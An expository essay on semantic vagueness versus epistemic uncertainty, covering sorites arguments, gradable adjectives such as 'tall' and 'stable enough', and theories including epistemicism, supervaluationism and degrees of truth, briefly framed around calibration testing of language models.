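# Semantic vagueness and epistemic uncertainty: why calibration tests on language models do not measure how they apply graded words

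## Two different reasons for being unsure whether someone is tall

Words such as "tall", "old" and "heap" are semantically vague, which means that no clear line divides the things they apply to from the things they do not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Either can make a speaker hesitate over the sentence "he is tall", and people sometimes express both kinds of hesitation as a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. It has recently become relevant to testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers judge the models' confidence by comparing it with how often the models are right.

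### Two men and a tape measure

Suppose that 195 cm clearly counts as tall for an adult man, that 165 cm clearly does not, and that speakers waver over 180 cm. One man has not been measured, but the evidence gives a 40% chance that he is 195 cm tall and a 60% chance that he is 165 cm. Another has just been measured at 180 cm. Someone who had to put a number on "he is tall" might reasonably answer 0.4 for both men.

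Measuring both men can change the answer about only one of them. If the unmeasured man turns out to be 195 cm, the answer about him goes to 1, and if he turns out to be 165 cm, it goes to 0. The answer about the man already known to be 180 cm stays at 0.4, and a more accurate tape measure would not change it.

The number for the unmeasured man is a credence, which is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a statement is true. "He is tall" is true if he is 195 cm and false if he is 165 cm, so the credence is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. This uncertainty is epistemic, and measuring him would remove it. Philosophers disagree about what the number for the 180 cm man represents. Some treat it as another credence, and others as a measure of how true the sentence is. For now, we can take it as a record of how willing the speaker is to call him tall.

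"Tall" is a vague predicate, which means it has borderline cases and no boundary that anyone can point to. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A stock example is a man who is 180 cm tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses an adult man of that height as a case where "tall or not" has no absolute answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a man of 1.8 metres for whom no amount of investigation could settle whether he is tall.

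The example does not depend on the exact height, because which heights are borderline varies with the speaker and the occasion. In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, the philosopher John MacFarlane (2019) describes a speaker who firmly intends to count American men over 195 cm as tall and those under 185 cm as not tall, and who is still undecided about 192 cm. For that speaker, the 180 cm man is clearly not tall, so the example would need a taller man but would otherwise stay the same.

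We can find out whether "Mary has 11 siblings" is true by counting her siblings. After counting them, we may still be unsure whether "Mary has many siblings" is true, because "many" does not refer to any particular number (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

### What the tape measure can and cannot establish

One instrument may settle a question that another leaves open, so the test has to cover more than tape measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy who looks as though he might or might not be obese. His mother can check whether his body mass index (his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres) exceeds 30. If she is still unsure, she can use a weight-for-height chart, though such charts ignore the ratio of fat to muscle. At each stage the boy is a borderline case only relative to a method. He would be an absolute borderline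 case if no possible inquiry could settle whether he is obese, and this is the sense that matters for vagueness.

The 180 cm man is meant to be borderline in the absolute sense. The speaker knows his height, which is the only fact about his body that bears on "tall". A full table of other men's heights would remove any ignorance about the group he is judged against, but the speaker would still hesitate over whether to call him tall.

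In a 1902 dictionary entry, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined a proposition as vague when there are possible situations about which it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have counted them as included or excluded. By "intrinsically", he meant that the uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is ignorant of something.

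A question can seem unanswerable because it contains a vague word and still have an answer. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" and notes that one can find the tail by tracing down from the rib cage. Repeated failure to answer a question is evidence that a case is borderline, but not proof, since the right method may be one that nobody has tried.

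The two kinds of hesitation also feel different. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, a discussion of Stephen Schiffer's theory of vagueness, compares guessing whether a penny landed heads with judging whether Harry, a borderline case, is bald. We are uncertain about the penny but ambivalent about Harry, meaning that we feel pulled both ways without supposing that the truth definitely lies on one side. Representing both attitudes as a credence of 0.5 would hide this difference.

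Crispin Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, draws out some of the differences. A credence between 0 and 1 typically rests on evidence that the believer takes to be less than the best possible, and the believer often has some idea how to improve it. It also tends to go with a belief about likelihood, so that someone fairly confident of rain tomorrow will also believe, outright, that rain is likely. Wright finds neither feature in a half-hearted verdict on a borderline case. Betting, the classic way to measure credence, fails as well, because there is no outcome to bet on. A bookmaker could take money on the unmeasured man and pay out once somebody had measured him, but it is hard to see what event would decide a bet on the man of 180 cm. (A philosopher who believes that "tall" has an exact but hidden boundary will reply that there is an outcome and that nobody can learn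 it.)

The 0.4 for the 180 cm man may still be a probability of some sort. Engineers who work with fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees, use an example similar to the tape measure. The contents of one bottle belong to the set of drinkable liquids to degree 0.91, and those of another have a 0.91 probability of being drinkable. When inspection shows that the first bottle contains beer and the second hydrochloric acid, the degree of membership stays at 0.91 but the probability drops to 0. Woodall and Davis (1994) replied that one can use probability in a way much closer to this use of fuzzy membership, which weakens the argument for fuzzy membership.

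They have a point, and it also applies to the two men. Measuring a man's height also would not change the probability that a randomly chosen English speaker would call a 180 cm man tall. The test shows only that the speaker's 0.4 for the 180 cm man does not come from doubt about his height.

Each example so far involves only one kind of hesitation, but a speaker can have both at once. In another of MacFarlane's examples, John does not know Mary's height. He gives a probability of 0.2 to each of two heights, about 173 cm and 178 cm, at which he would be unsure whether to call her tall. He gives 0.3 to about 193 cm, where he would call her tall without reservation, and 0.3 to about 142 cm, where he would deny that she is tall. If John's probabilities are sound, there is a 0.6 chance that measuring Mary will end his hesitation and a 0.4 chance that he will learn her exact height and still hesitate.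 It is disputed whether, and by what rules, a single number can represent John's state of mind before the measurement.

### Why nobody can find the boundary

One might still suspect that "tall" has a boundary and that speakers have not looked hard enough. The sorites argument shows why looking does not help. The name comes from the Greek *soros*, "heap", and the first version, about grains, usually goes to the credit of Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. With heights in place of grains, it runs:

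- Premise 1: A man of 200 cm is tall.
- Premise 2: If a man of 200 cm is tall, then a man of 199.9 cm is tall.
- Premise 3: If a man of 199.9 cm is tall, then a man of 199.8 cm is tall.
- The premises continue in the same way, a millimetre at a time.
- Premise 501: If a man of 150.1 cm is tall, then a man of 150 cm is tall.
- Conclusion: A man of 150 cm is tall.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 rests on the idea that one millimetre is too small a difference to turn a tall man into one who is not tall. Philosophers call this property of a word its tolerance, and it supports every later premise equally well. The argument uses only one rule, which is to infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Premises 1 and 2 imply that a man of 199.9 cm is tall, that result and premise 3 imply the same for 199.8 cm, and 500 applications of the rule lead to the false conclusion that a man of 150 cm is tall.

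According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs a series of values ordered on the dimension that determines whether a word applies. Neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first value and false of the last. Heights can form such a series for "tall", as ages can for "old".

The argument also runs upwards. If a man of 150 cm is not tall, and adding a millimetre never makes a man tall, then a man of 200 cm is not tall. So the problem does not come from using "tall" too generously at the start.

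Someone who accepts the rule and premise 1 but rejects the conclusion seems to have to reject at least one of the other premises. But rejecting one means saying that some man is tall while a man one millimetre shorter is not. Whatever height a speaker picks as the boundary, the height one millimetre below is an equally good choice. Some philosophers accept that there is such a man and hold that nobody can know which he is, while others revise the logic or the notion of truth that the argument assumes. The argument already gives every height to the millimetre, so the failure to find the boundary does not come from missing measurements.

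Adding a middle category of borderline men, between the tall and the not tall, does not help much either. There would then have to be a last clearly tall man and a first borderline one in the series, and they are no easier to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this category to twilight, which lies between day and night and has an equally unclear beginning.

People can decide on a boundary for a vague word. A basketball coach might announce that "tall" means at least 190 cm, which could be a sensible rule for the team. But the coach has replaced the vague word with a precise one, not discovered where the ordinary word stops applying. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it.

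### Neighbouring notions, and the question for language models

Vagueness differs from ambiguity, in which a word has several separate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Vagueness also differs from generality, which Eklund illustrates in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2013) with the reply "he is in some bar". The reply is unspecific about where the man is, but it does not describe a borderline case.

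Language models now have to act on vague words as well as produce them. A user may tell a software agent to "slightly increase" a budget, and the agent must choose a figure. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) uses a controlled version of this task, in which a model receives a request to raise an allocation by a vaguely described amount and issues a command containing a number, and a fixed program evaluates the result. The agent may know the current budget to the cent and still be unsure how much "slightly" is, just as a speaker may know that someone is 180 cm tall and still be unsure whether that counts as tall.

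A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration tests do not measure how well a model applies "tall" to the man of 180 cm, even though "0.4" is a natural answer about both him and the unmeasured man.

If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can we infer anything about how it applies words such as "tall", "slightly" or "likely" once it knows the facts?

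## How gradable predicates such as "tall" and "stable enough" work

Linguists usually analyse "She is tall" as a comparison between a measurement, her height, and a threshold for counting as tall. A speaker can be unsure about either the height or the threshold.

"Tall" is a gradable predicate, which means that things satisfy it to a greater or lesser extent. A man can be taller than his brother, very tall, or tall enough to reach a shelf.

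### A measurement and a threshold

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally (2005) assume that an adjective such as "tall" maps each person to a degree, or point on a scale. A scale consists of a set of degrees, the dimension they measure (such as height, cost or temperature) and an order. "Tall" and "short" use the same heights in opposite orders, so Ann is taller than Ben exactly when Ben is shorter than Ann.

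"Ann is taller than Ben" compares two heights. "Ann is tall" compares her height with a standard that the sentence leaves out. In simplified form:

"x is tall" is true if and only if height(x) ≥ θ(tall, C)

Here x is a person and height(x) is that person's height. C is the comparison class, the group the speaker compares x with. The threshold θ (theta) is the minimum height that counts as "tall" within C, and "≥" means "is at least".

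Kennedy and McNally's formula is ∃d [standard(d)(tall)(C) ∧ tall(d)(x)]. This means that there is a degree d that meets the standard for "tall" relative to C, and x is tall to degree d. No word in "Ann is tall" corresponds to "standard", so they assign that part of the meaning to a silent element called *pos*, short for "positive form". They adopt it mainly for convenience, though they note that some languages, including Mandarin, mark the positive form with an audible element.

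The comparison class can change the threshold for "tall" considerably. Suppose speakers call jockeys tall at about 167 cm and above, and professional basketball players tall at about 207 cm and above. A man of 180 cm is then tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player.

Speakers often leave the listener to work out the comparison class. Potts (2024) points out in *Vagueness and context dependence* that "an expensive BMW" can mean expensive for a BMW or expensive for a car. The size of a "really tall snowman" depends on whether a two-year-old or a group of students built it. Kennedy and McNally use the example of the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission. "The mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions, but true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, which include compasses and mountain bikes. A listener who cannot tell which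 class the speaker has in mind lacks a fact about the conversation, and can ask.

Naming the class does not make the threshold sharp. A jockey of 166 cm may be as borderline among jockeys as the man of 180 cm is among men in general. The average height of the class gives the wrong threshold if used alone, although Kennedy and McNally describe the standard for "tall" as a norm or average, without fully defining it. For American men, Burnett and Sutton (2020), in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, put the average at 5 ft 9 in (about 175 cm) and treat anyone over 6 ft (about 183 cm) as clearly tall. The borderline cases lie in between. If "tall" meant "above average", a man a millimetre over the average would be tall, and nobody who knew both the average and a man's height would hesitate over whether he was tall.

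Being gradable and being vague are different properties. Height comes in degrees, but "taller than 180 cm" is precise because a good enough measurement settles every case. The vagueness of "tall" comes from its threshold, which "taller than 180 cm" replaces with a number. Words can also be vague without being grammatically gradable. For example, "heap" has borderline cases, but English has no "heaper" or "very heap".

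### Relative and absolute adjectives

Some gradable adjectives do not seem to need a threshold from context. Kennedy and McNally call "tall" and "expensive" relative adjectives, because their standards depend on a comparison class. They call adjectives such as "full", "straight", "open" and "bent" absolute. "Open" and "bent" require only more than the minimum, so a door with any gap is open and a rod with any bend is bent. "Full" and "straight" require the maximum, so a full glass has no room left and a straight rod has no bend. All four words are still gradable, because one rod can be straighter than another, for example. "Extinct" is not gradable, since it makes little sense to call one species more extinct than another.

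Kennedy and McNally argue that the difference comes largely from the shape of the scale. If a scale has an endpoint, the endpoint can serve as the standard. Otherwise, speakers get a standard from the comparison class.

Linguists test whether an adjective's scale has endpoints by looking at which modifiers the adjective accepts. "Half" picks out the midpoint between a minimum and a maximum, so it needs a scale with both. A glass can be half full, but "the rope is half long" sounds odd. "Completely", "fully" and "100%" pick out the maximum, so they need a scale that has one. Antonyms share a scale but order it in opposite directions, so the maximum for one is the minimum for the other. Testing both words in a pair therefore shows which endpoints the scale has.

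| Scale | Example pair | With "completely" or "fully" |
|---|---|---|
| No endpoints | tall / short | odd with both |
| Minimum only | bent / straight | "fully straight", but not "fully bent" |
| Maximum only | safe / dangerous | "completely safe", but not "completely dangerous" |
| Both endpoints | full / empty | natural with both |

"Completely short" sounds odd, which supports the entry for "tall" even though heights seem to start at zero. If zero were on the scale that "tall" and "short" share, "completely short" should describe something at zero.

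The two kinds of adjective also support different inferences. If "straight" requires the maximum and rod A is straighter than rod B, then B falls short of the maximum and is not straight. If "bent" requires only more than the minimum and A is more bent than B, then A is bent. Nothing similar follows from "Ann is taller than Ben", since both, one or neither may be tall.

Absolute adjectives such as "full" also resist the sorites argument. In an example Potts repeats from Kennedy, a theatre with someone in every seat is full, but few people will accept that any theatre with one fewer person than a full theatre is also full. People can say exactly where that premise fails, which nobody can do for the premise that anyone a millimetre shorter than a tall person is also tall.

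People sometimes use "empty" and "full" loosely. They call a theatre empty when it has a handful of people in it, or a petrol tank full when it could take a little more. Kennedy and McNally reply that such statements may be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. How close they need to be depends on the context, including the size of the theatre and how many people were expected.

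That reply reintroduces some vagueness, because "close enough" has no clear limit, but Burnett and Sutton show that the resulting sorites argument works in only one direction. For a passenger who gets carsick and wants to travel on straight roads, if one road counts as straight, so does a road with one more millimetre of bend, and a sorites argument can begin. The reverse argument starts with a road that is not straight and removes a millimetre of bend at a time. It fails at the last step, because nobody would describe a perfectly straight road as not straight. With "tall", the sorites argument works equally well in both directions.

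Evidence from ordinary speakers only partly fits the theory. Potts ran a classroom exercise based on an experiment by Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz, in which people respond to requests such as "the straight one" when there are two objects to choose from. If neither object is perfectly straight, the strict meaning makes the request impossible to fulfil. In 2024, 37 of 61 respondents said it was impossible, while 24 picked an object, many of them apparently taking "straight" to mean "straighter". However, only 39 of the 61 called a control request impossible when it failed to single out one object, so the exercise itself seems to have encouraged people to choose something, which weakens the evidence against the theory. The result for "striped" is harder to reconcile with the theory. When both objects had stripes, only 25 of the 61 said there was no such thing as "the striped one", compared with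 55 of 65 in 2019.

### Where "stable" belongs

The modifier tests suggest at first that "stable" is an absolute adjective like "safe". "Completely stable" and "slightly unstable" are natural, while "slightly stable" is odd. "Completely unstable" is also common, but "completely" does not mark an endpoint there. Kennedy and McNally note that "completely" and "totally" sometimes mean little more than "very", and that we can tell the two uses apart by adding that something could have more of the property. "The line is totally straight, though you can make it straighter" is a contradiction, while "This ladder is completely unstable, and that one is even worse" is not. The pattern makes sense if "stable" describes a lack of wobble, as "safe" describes a lack of danger.

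Other sentences suggest that "stable" does not always require maximum stability. Someone can say without contradiction that a stepladder is more stable than an extension ladder and that both are stable. The comparison class matters too, since a ladder can be very stable for a ladder and still move too much for an operating table.

The likely explanation is that "stable" can use more than one scale. One scale measures how much a thing moves in ordinary use, and it ends at no movement at all. Another measures how much load or force a thing can take before it tips, slides or buckles, and it has no maximum, because a wider base or a stronger frame can always add more. "Stable" behaves like "straight" on the movement scale and like "tall" on the load scale. Kennedy and McNally allow for this, since strictly speaking they classify an adjective on a given interpretation. Sassoon, in *Tests of scale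 structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, also warns that the standard tests must account for the different interpretations of such adjectives. Whether a ladder will hold a person is mainly a question about load, so "stable" is best treated as relative in that use.

### How "enough" changes the threshold

A phrase beginning with "for" can name a comparison class, as in "tall for a three-year-old", which compares a child with other three-year-olds. In "this hat is expensive for a three-year-old", an example from Bylinina's *Functional Standards and the Absolute / Relative Distinction*, the phrase instead identifies who will wear the hat, and the sentence means that the price is too high given that wearer. "Enough" lets a speaker state this kind of standard explicitly.

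Meier (2003), in *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That*, analyses "enough" as a comparison between two extents on a scale. One is the extent that the thing actually has, and the other is the least extent that would make some further thing possible. Hacquard (2005), in *Aspect and Actuality Entailment*, sets out a simplified version for "Mary is old enough to drive":

age(Mary) ≥ MIN{d : in some accessible world, Mary's age is d and she drives}

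The expression in braces is a set of ages, and MIN gives the lowest. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. The accessible worlds are those that meet the conditions the speaker has in mind, here those where people obey the driving laws. If the legal driving age is 18, the lowest age in the set is 18, and the sentence is true of Mary if she is at least 18. It can be true even if she has never driven. In Hacquard's example, Mary is old enough to drive but does not because she is legally blind.

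Whether someone is "old enough" or "tall enough" depends on the purpose and the relevant kind of possibility, not on a comparison class. Someone can be old enough to drive without being old, and a short man can be tall enough to reach a low shelf. *Syntactic autonomy and result clauses*, which summarises Meier's analysis, reports part of the evidence for a hidden "can" or "may" in these sentences. Speakers can add such a word to "Bertha is old enough to drive a car" and make the meaning more precise without changing it. The choice between "can" and "may" matters because a tall 12-year-old may be old enough to drive in the sense of reaching the pedals but not in the sense of being allowed on the road.

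"Too" applies above a maximum, while "enough" applies from a minimum upwards. In an example from Erlewine (2024), Fred can drive between the ages of 18 and 70. He is old enough from exactly 18 onwards and too old only once he is over 70.

Linguists disagree about what else "enough" contributes. In French, the sentence *Jean a été assez rapide pour s'enfuir* ("Jean was quick enough to escape") implies that he did escape, because the verb form presents a completed event. With *était*, which presents an ongoing state, he may not have escaped. Hacquard argues that Meier's analysis cannot explain this. To get the implication, Meier has to restrict the accessible worlds to the actual one. If Jean did not escape, the set of degrees at which he escapes is then empty and has no minimum, so the sentence is neither true nor false, when it should be false. Hacquard proposes instead that the sentence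 asserts that Jean escaped and presupposes that some degree of quickness was both necessary and sufficient for escaping.

Nadathur, in *Implicative inferences and causality in enough and too constructions*, replies that this is too strong. A French speaker can use the completed form to say that Amira was old enough to drink alcohol but never drank any. Reaching the legal age is necessary for drinking legally, but it does not make anyone drink. Nadathur therefore keeps only the claim that a certain degree is necessary for the result and that the subject reaches it. For capacities that people can exercise, such as speed, there is also a background assumption that using the capacity to that degree brings about the result. *Enough, too, and causal dependence* (2018) offers a simpler account, in which "enough" just means reaching the lower bound of an interval and the implication comes from how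 the two clauses combine.

Amira's case seems to me decisive against making sufficiency part of every "enough".

The ladder example does not depend on how linguists settle the remaining questions, because "the ladder is stable enough to hold her" is a claim about what the ladder can do now. The claim can be true even if nobody ever climbs the ladder.

### One ladder and two kinds of doubt

Let a ladder's capacity be the greatest load, in kilograms, that it can take in its present position without tipping, sliding or buckling. For a person who stands still, the analysis gives:

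"The ladder is stable enough to hold an 80 kg person" is true if and only if capacity(ladder) ≥ 80

The purpose sets the threshold for "stable enough". Suppose nobody has tested the ladder, and its age and condition suggest a 90% chance that its capacity is 150 kg and a 10% chance that it is 60 kg. A careful speaker will have a credence of 0.9 that the ladder is stable enough. Loading it with 80 kg of sandbags will move that credence to 1 or 0. The doubt is epistemic, like the doubt about the unmeasured man, even though "stable" on its own is vague.

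Suppose an engineer has tested a different ladder and found that its capacity is 95 kg. Someone asks whether it is "stable enough" without saying for what. *Sufficiency and Excess* raises the question of whether such statements always mean enough for some particular thing. Often the speaker has a purpose in mind but leaves it out. The ladder is stable enough if an 80 kg person will stand on it, but not if that person will also carry 20 kg of tools, which raises the threshold to 100 kg. A listener who does not know the purpose can ask, so this uncertainty is also epistemic, though it is about the speaker's intentions rather than the ladder.

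But the answer may be "just for general use around the house", which does not specify a load. A capacity of 20 kg is clearly too little for general use and 300 kg is clearly plenty, but there is no exact capacity at which a ladder becomes good enough. The 95 kg ladder may be a borderline case, and another load test would not settle whether it is good enough.

An unstated safety margin has the same effect even when the purpose is clear. Suppose the ladder must hold an 80 kg person "with a sensible margin". The ladder passes with a margin of 10%, which puts the threshold at 88 kg, but fails with a margin of 25%, which puts it at 100 kg. If a workplace rule sets the margin at 25%, a speaker who hesitates can look it up. If there is no rule and the speaker has not settled on a figure, there is no margin to look up, and someone has to choose one, as the basketball coach chose a height.

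The full phrase "stable enough to hold an 80 kg person" is not perfectly precise either. Nadathur distinguishes the least degree that makes a result possible from the least degree that guarantees it, and these can differ. Suppose an 80 kg person who stumbles puts a brief load of 110 kg on the ladder. The ladder needs a capacity of at least 80 kg to hold that person at all, and at least 110 kg to be sure of holding them if they stumble. The 95 kg ladder lies between the two figures. On Meier's analysis, whether it is stable enough depends on which possibilities count, and a speaker may not have decided whether stumbles do. "Hold" can also be vague, since a ladder may stay up while swaying alarmingly. Once the speaker has specified which movements and how much sway matter, any remaining doubt is about the physics.

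A ladder can raise both kinds of doubt at once, as Mary's height did for John. Suppose the ladder is untested and the request is for a sensible margin over 80 kg. The evidence gives a 10% chance that the ladder's capacity is 60 kg, a 50% chance that it is 95 kg and a 40% chance that it is 150 kg. At 60 kg the ladder fails whatever the margin, and at 150 kg it passes on any margin up to 87.5%. A load test therefore has a 50% chance of settling the question. It also has a 50% chance of showing that the capacity is 95 kg, in which case the speaker still has to decide how much margin is sensible.

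## Whether vague words have hidden sharp boundaries

Some philosophers hold that vague words already have exact thresholds, and that speakers hesitate over borderline cases because they cannot find out where those thresholds lie. On this view, the hesitation over the 180 cm man is a kind of ignorance, but measuring him would not remove it. Likewise, the sensible safety margin for the 95 kg ladder would not be something left for someone to decide after the load test, because the threshold would already exist.

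### Epistemicism

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who states its central claim in *Précis of "Vagueness"*: a vague sentence about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. If the boundary for "tall" among adult men is 179.6 cm, then a man of 180 cm is tall, just as a man of 200 cm is.

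Williamson's main argument starts from two principles about truth. "He is tall" is true if and only if he is tall, and it is false if and only if he is not tall. Now suppose that the sentence is neither true nor false:

1. "He is tall" is not true, so he is not tall.
2. "He is tall" is not false, so it is not the case that he is not tall.

These two results contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both principles must accept bivalence, the claim that the sentence is either true or false. If "tall" is either true or false of every man in the sorites series, then the series has a boundary where a tall man stands next to one who is not tall. The sorites argument therefore has a false premise, but nobody can tell which one.

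Opponents can avoid this argument by rejecting the two principles for borderline cases. Robert Williams's survey article *Vagueness* describes this as a known drawback of letting some sentences be neither true nor false. Williamson thinks the drawback is too serious, because classical logic is simple and powerful, has a long record of success, and fits well with established theories in other fields.

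Epistemicists also have to explain why nobody can find the boundary. Williamson starts from the idea that a belief which is true by luck is not knowledge. Someone who glances at a stadium and correctly guesses that it holds exactly 20,000 people does not know this, because they would have guessed the same if there had been 19,990. Knowledge needs a margin for error. On his account, a person knows something only if the sentence expressing the belief would also be true in every slightly different situation in which they formed the same belief in the same way.

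The other part of the explanation is that the boundary depends on how a whole community uses "tall", and small changes in usage would move it. If English speakers had been slightly stricter, the boundary might have been 180.3 cm instead of 179.6 cm. Someone who believes that a man of 180 cm is tall would still have believed that sentence for the same reasons, but it would have been false, so their actual belief is true only by luck. No small change in usage would move the boundary to 200 cm, so we can know that a man of 200 cm is tall. Measuring the 180 cm man gives no information about the boundary.

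This explanation relies on comparing the actual situation with ones in which "tall" has a slightly different meaning. Unlike the person at the stadium, who could have been wrong about the number of people, the person who calls the 180 cm man tall could have been wrong only if the word had meant something else. It is debatable whether that possibility should count against this person's knowledge.

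The most common objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems to put the boundary at 179.6 cm rather than 179.7 cm, since no speaker intended either. Epistemicists reply that usage fixes meaning in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. That could explain why a boundary would be unknowable, but it gives no reason to think there is one. Williams adds that people are comfortable with the idea that one lottery ticket will win, even though nobody knows in advance which. If our only problem with "tall" were ignorance, we should be equally comfortable with the idea that some man in the series is the last tall one, but most people find it incredible. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, calls the defences of epistemicism resourceful but dismisses them as "merely tours de force".

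### Watson's version without a dividing line

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, keeps bivalence but gives up the single boundary. Watson describes a wall that fades from black to white, printed by a dot-matrix printer. Every point on it is black or white, and the grey in the middle is a mixture of the two, with points of each colour so close together that no line separates them. Watson suggests that "tall" works the same way. Every borderline height either counts as tall or does not, but the two kinds are mixed, and heights that count as tall become more common towards the top of the range.

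Watson reasons that usage determines meaning and that people use vague words erratically in borderline cases, so we should expect a vague word's extension, the set of things it applies to, to be erratic too. Watson asks us to imagine a jury of ideally competent speakers who rule on every possible use of a word. A statement is false if they agree that it is false, and true otherwise.

On this view, a man of 180 cm could be tall while a man of 180.1 cm is not. Watson points out that a man with more hair may be bald when one with less is not, because the arrangement of the hair also matters. But only height matters to whether someone is "tall", as Weatherson (2004) notes in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*. For that word, the view conflicts with the very plausible rule that anyone taller than a tall man is also tall.

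The proposal also leaves at least one hidden boundary. Watson holds that the mixed region has no sharp edge. But if every man over 195 cm is tall, there must be some lowest height above which every man is tall, and nobody can say what it is.

### Supervaluationism

Kit Fine explains vagueness as incomplete meaning rather than ignorance. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), he invents a word that applies to numbers above 15 and does not apply to numbers below 13. These rules leave 14 open, so someone who asks whether the word applies to 14 has not overlooked anything.

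A sharpening gives a vague word an exact threshold without changing any of its clear cases. On Fine's theory, called supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening and false if it is false on every one. Suppose the admissible thresholds for "tall" run from 176 cm to 186 cm. Then "he is tall" is true of a man of 190 cm and false of a man of 170 cm. It is neither true nor false of a man of 180 cm, because he reaches some of the thresholds but not others.

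Fine's main argument for supervaluationism is that it correctly handles the connections between borderline statements. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes both words true of one shade. "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled, because some sharpenings make both parts true. Supervaluationism also makes "he is tall or he is not tall" true for the 180 cm man, since every sharpening makes one of the two parts true.

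This lets Fine keep classical logic without bivalence. If "he is tall" is false on at least one sharpening, it does not follow that he is not tall, so the first step of Williamson's argument fails.

On this theory, the statement "some man in the sorites series is tall while the next man is not" is true because every sharpening has a last tall man. But different sharpenings pick different men, so the statement is not true of any particular pair. Critics object that it is hard to see how the statement can be true if no particular pair makes it true.

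Fine replies with an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution, as long as it keeps the same meaning throughout. But "John went to the bank" is true on only the first reading, and "John did not go to the bank" is true on only the second. So a statement with "or" can be true on every reading even though neither half is. The example shows that the pattern is coherent, but Fine admits that parts of the resulting logic remain counterintuitive. He accepts them because no other treatment he considers handles the pink and red blob correctly.

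### Degrees of truth

Another option is to let truth come in degrees. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Nicholas Smith argues that some sentences are truer than the false ones but less true than the true ones. Under his closeness definition, a word is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter to the word, applying it to each gives statements that are very similar in how true they are. According to Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith: Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Smith uses this definition to explain both borderline cases and why the sorites argument seems convincing.

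For example, the degree of truth of "he is tall" might rise evenly from 0 at 176 cm to 1 at 186 cm. The sentence would then be true to degree 0.4 for a man of 180 cm, and each millimetre would change the degree by 0.01. Under one common rule, a conditional's degree of truth is 1 minus any drop in degree from its first part to its second. "If a man of 180 cm is tall, then a man of 179.9 cm is tall" is therefore true to degree 0.99. Each such premise seems acceptable because it is almost completely true, but the drops add up, so a chain of a hundred premises can lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

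In many degree theories, a statement with "and" also has the lower of its two parts' degrees, a statement with "or" has the higher, and a denial has 1 minus the degree of what it denies. If the two parts of "He is tall and he is not tall" have degrees of 0.4 and 0.6, the whole statement then has a degree of 0.4, although many people would call it simply false.

Fine's blob example shows that the problem is more general. Suppose "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each true to degree 0.5. Any rule that calculates the degree of an "and" sentence only from the degrees of its parts must give "the blob is pink and the blob is red" the same degree as "the blob is pink and the blob is pink". But the first should be false, because nothing can be both pink and red, while the second should have a degree of 0.5, because it just repeats that the blob is pink.

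Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, treats this as an objection about how people ordinarily use compound sentences, and argues that degree theorists have already answered it several times. Usage gives them some support, because people do not always treat an apparent contradiction about a borderline case as plainly false. Watson, who rejects degrees of truth, concedes that speakers accept remarks such as "he didn't plant the petunias, but he didn't not plant them". This helps degree theorists with "he is tall and he is not tall" more than with the blob, where they still have to explain why "pink and red" sounds so much worse than "pink and small".

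Degree theories can also seem too precise, since nothing about English appears to make a borderline sentence's degree of truth 0.4 rather than 0.41. Smith's theory, fuzzy plurivaluationism, deals with this by allowing many equally acceptable assignments of degrees.

### Why the rival theories have hidden boundaries too

MacFarlane points out that all three theories imply a boundary that nobody can find. Many people reject epistemicism because they cannot believe in such a boundary, but this is therefore a poor reason to prefer the other two theories. If some sentences are neither true nor false, the boundary lies between the shortest man who can truly be called tall and the tallest man who cannot. If truth comes in degrees, it lies between the shortest man of whom "tall" is fully true and the tallest of whom it is less than fully true. The examples above put both boundaries at 186 cm for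 convenience, but no study of English could show that they are at 186 cm and not 186.1 cm.

Fine answers that "admissible" is itself vague. More than one set of sharpenings is then acceptable, as is more than one set of such sets, and so on indefinitely. A statement is true without qualification only if it is true whichever acceptable sets are chosen. But MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, counts theories that make the choice of sharpenings vague among those that still need boundaries no one can find. The same question arises about which assignments of degrees are acceptable on Smith's theory.

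Williamson concludes that we may as well accept hidden boundaries and keep the simpler logic. MacFarlane concludes that we should reject every theory with hidden boundaries, because such boundaries make communication impossible to explain.

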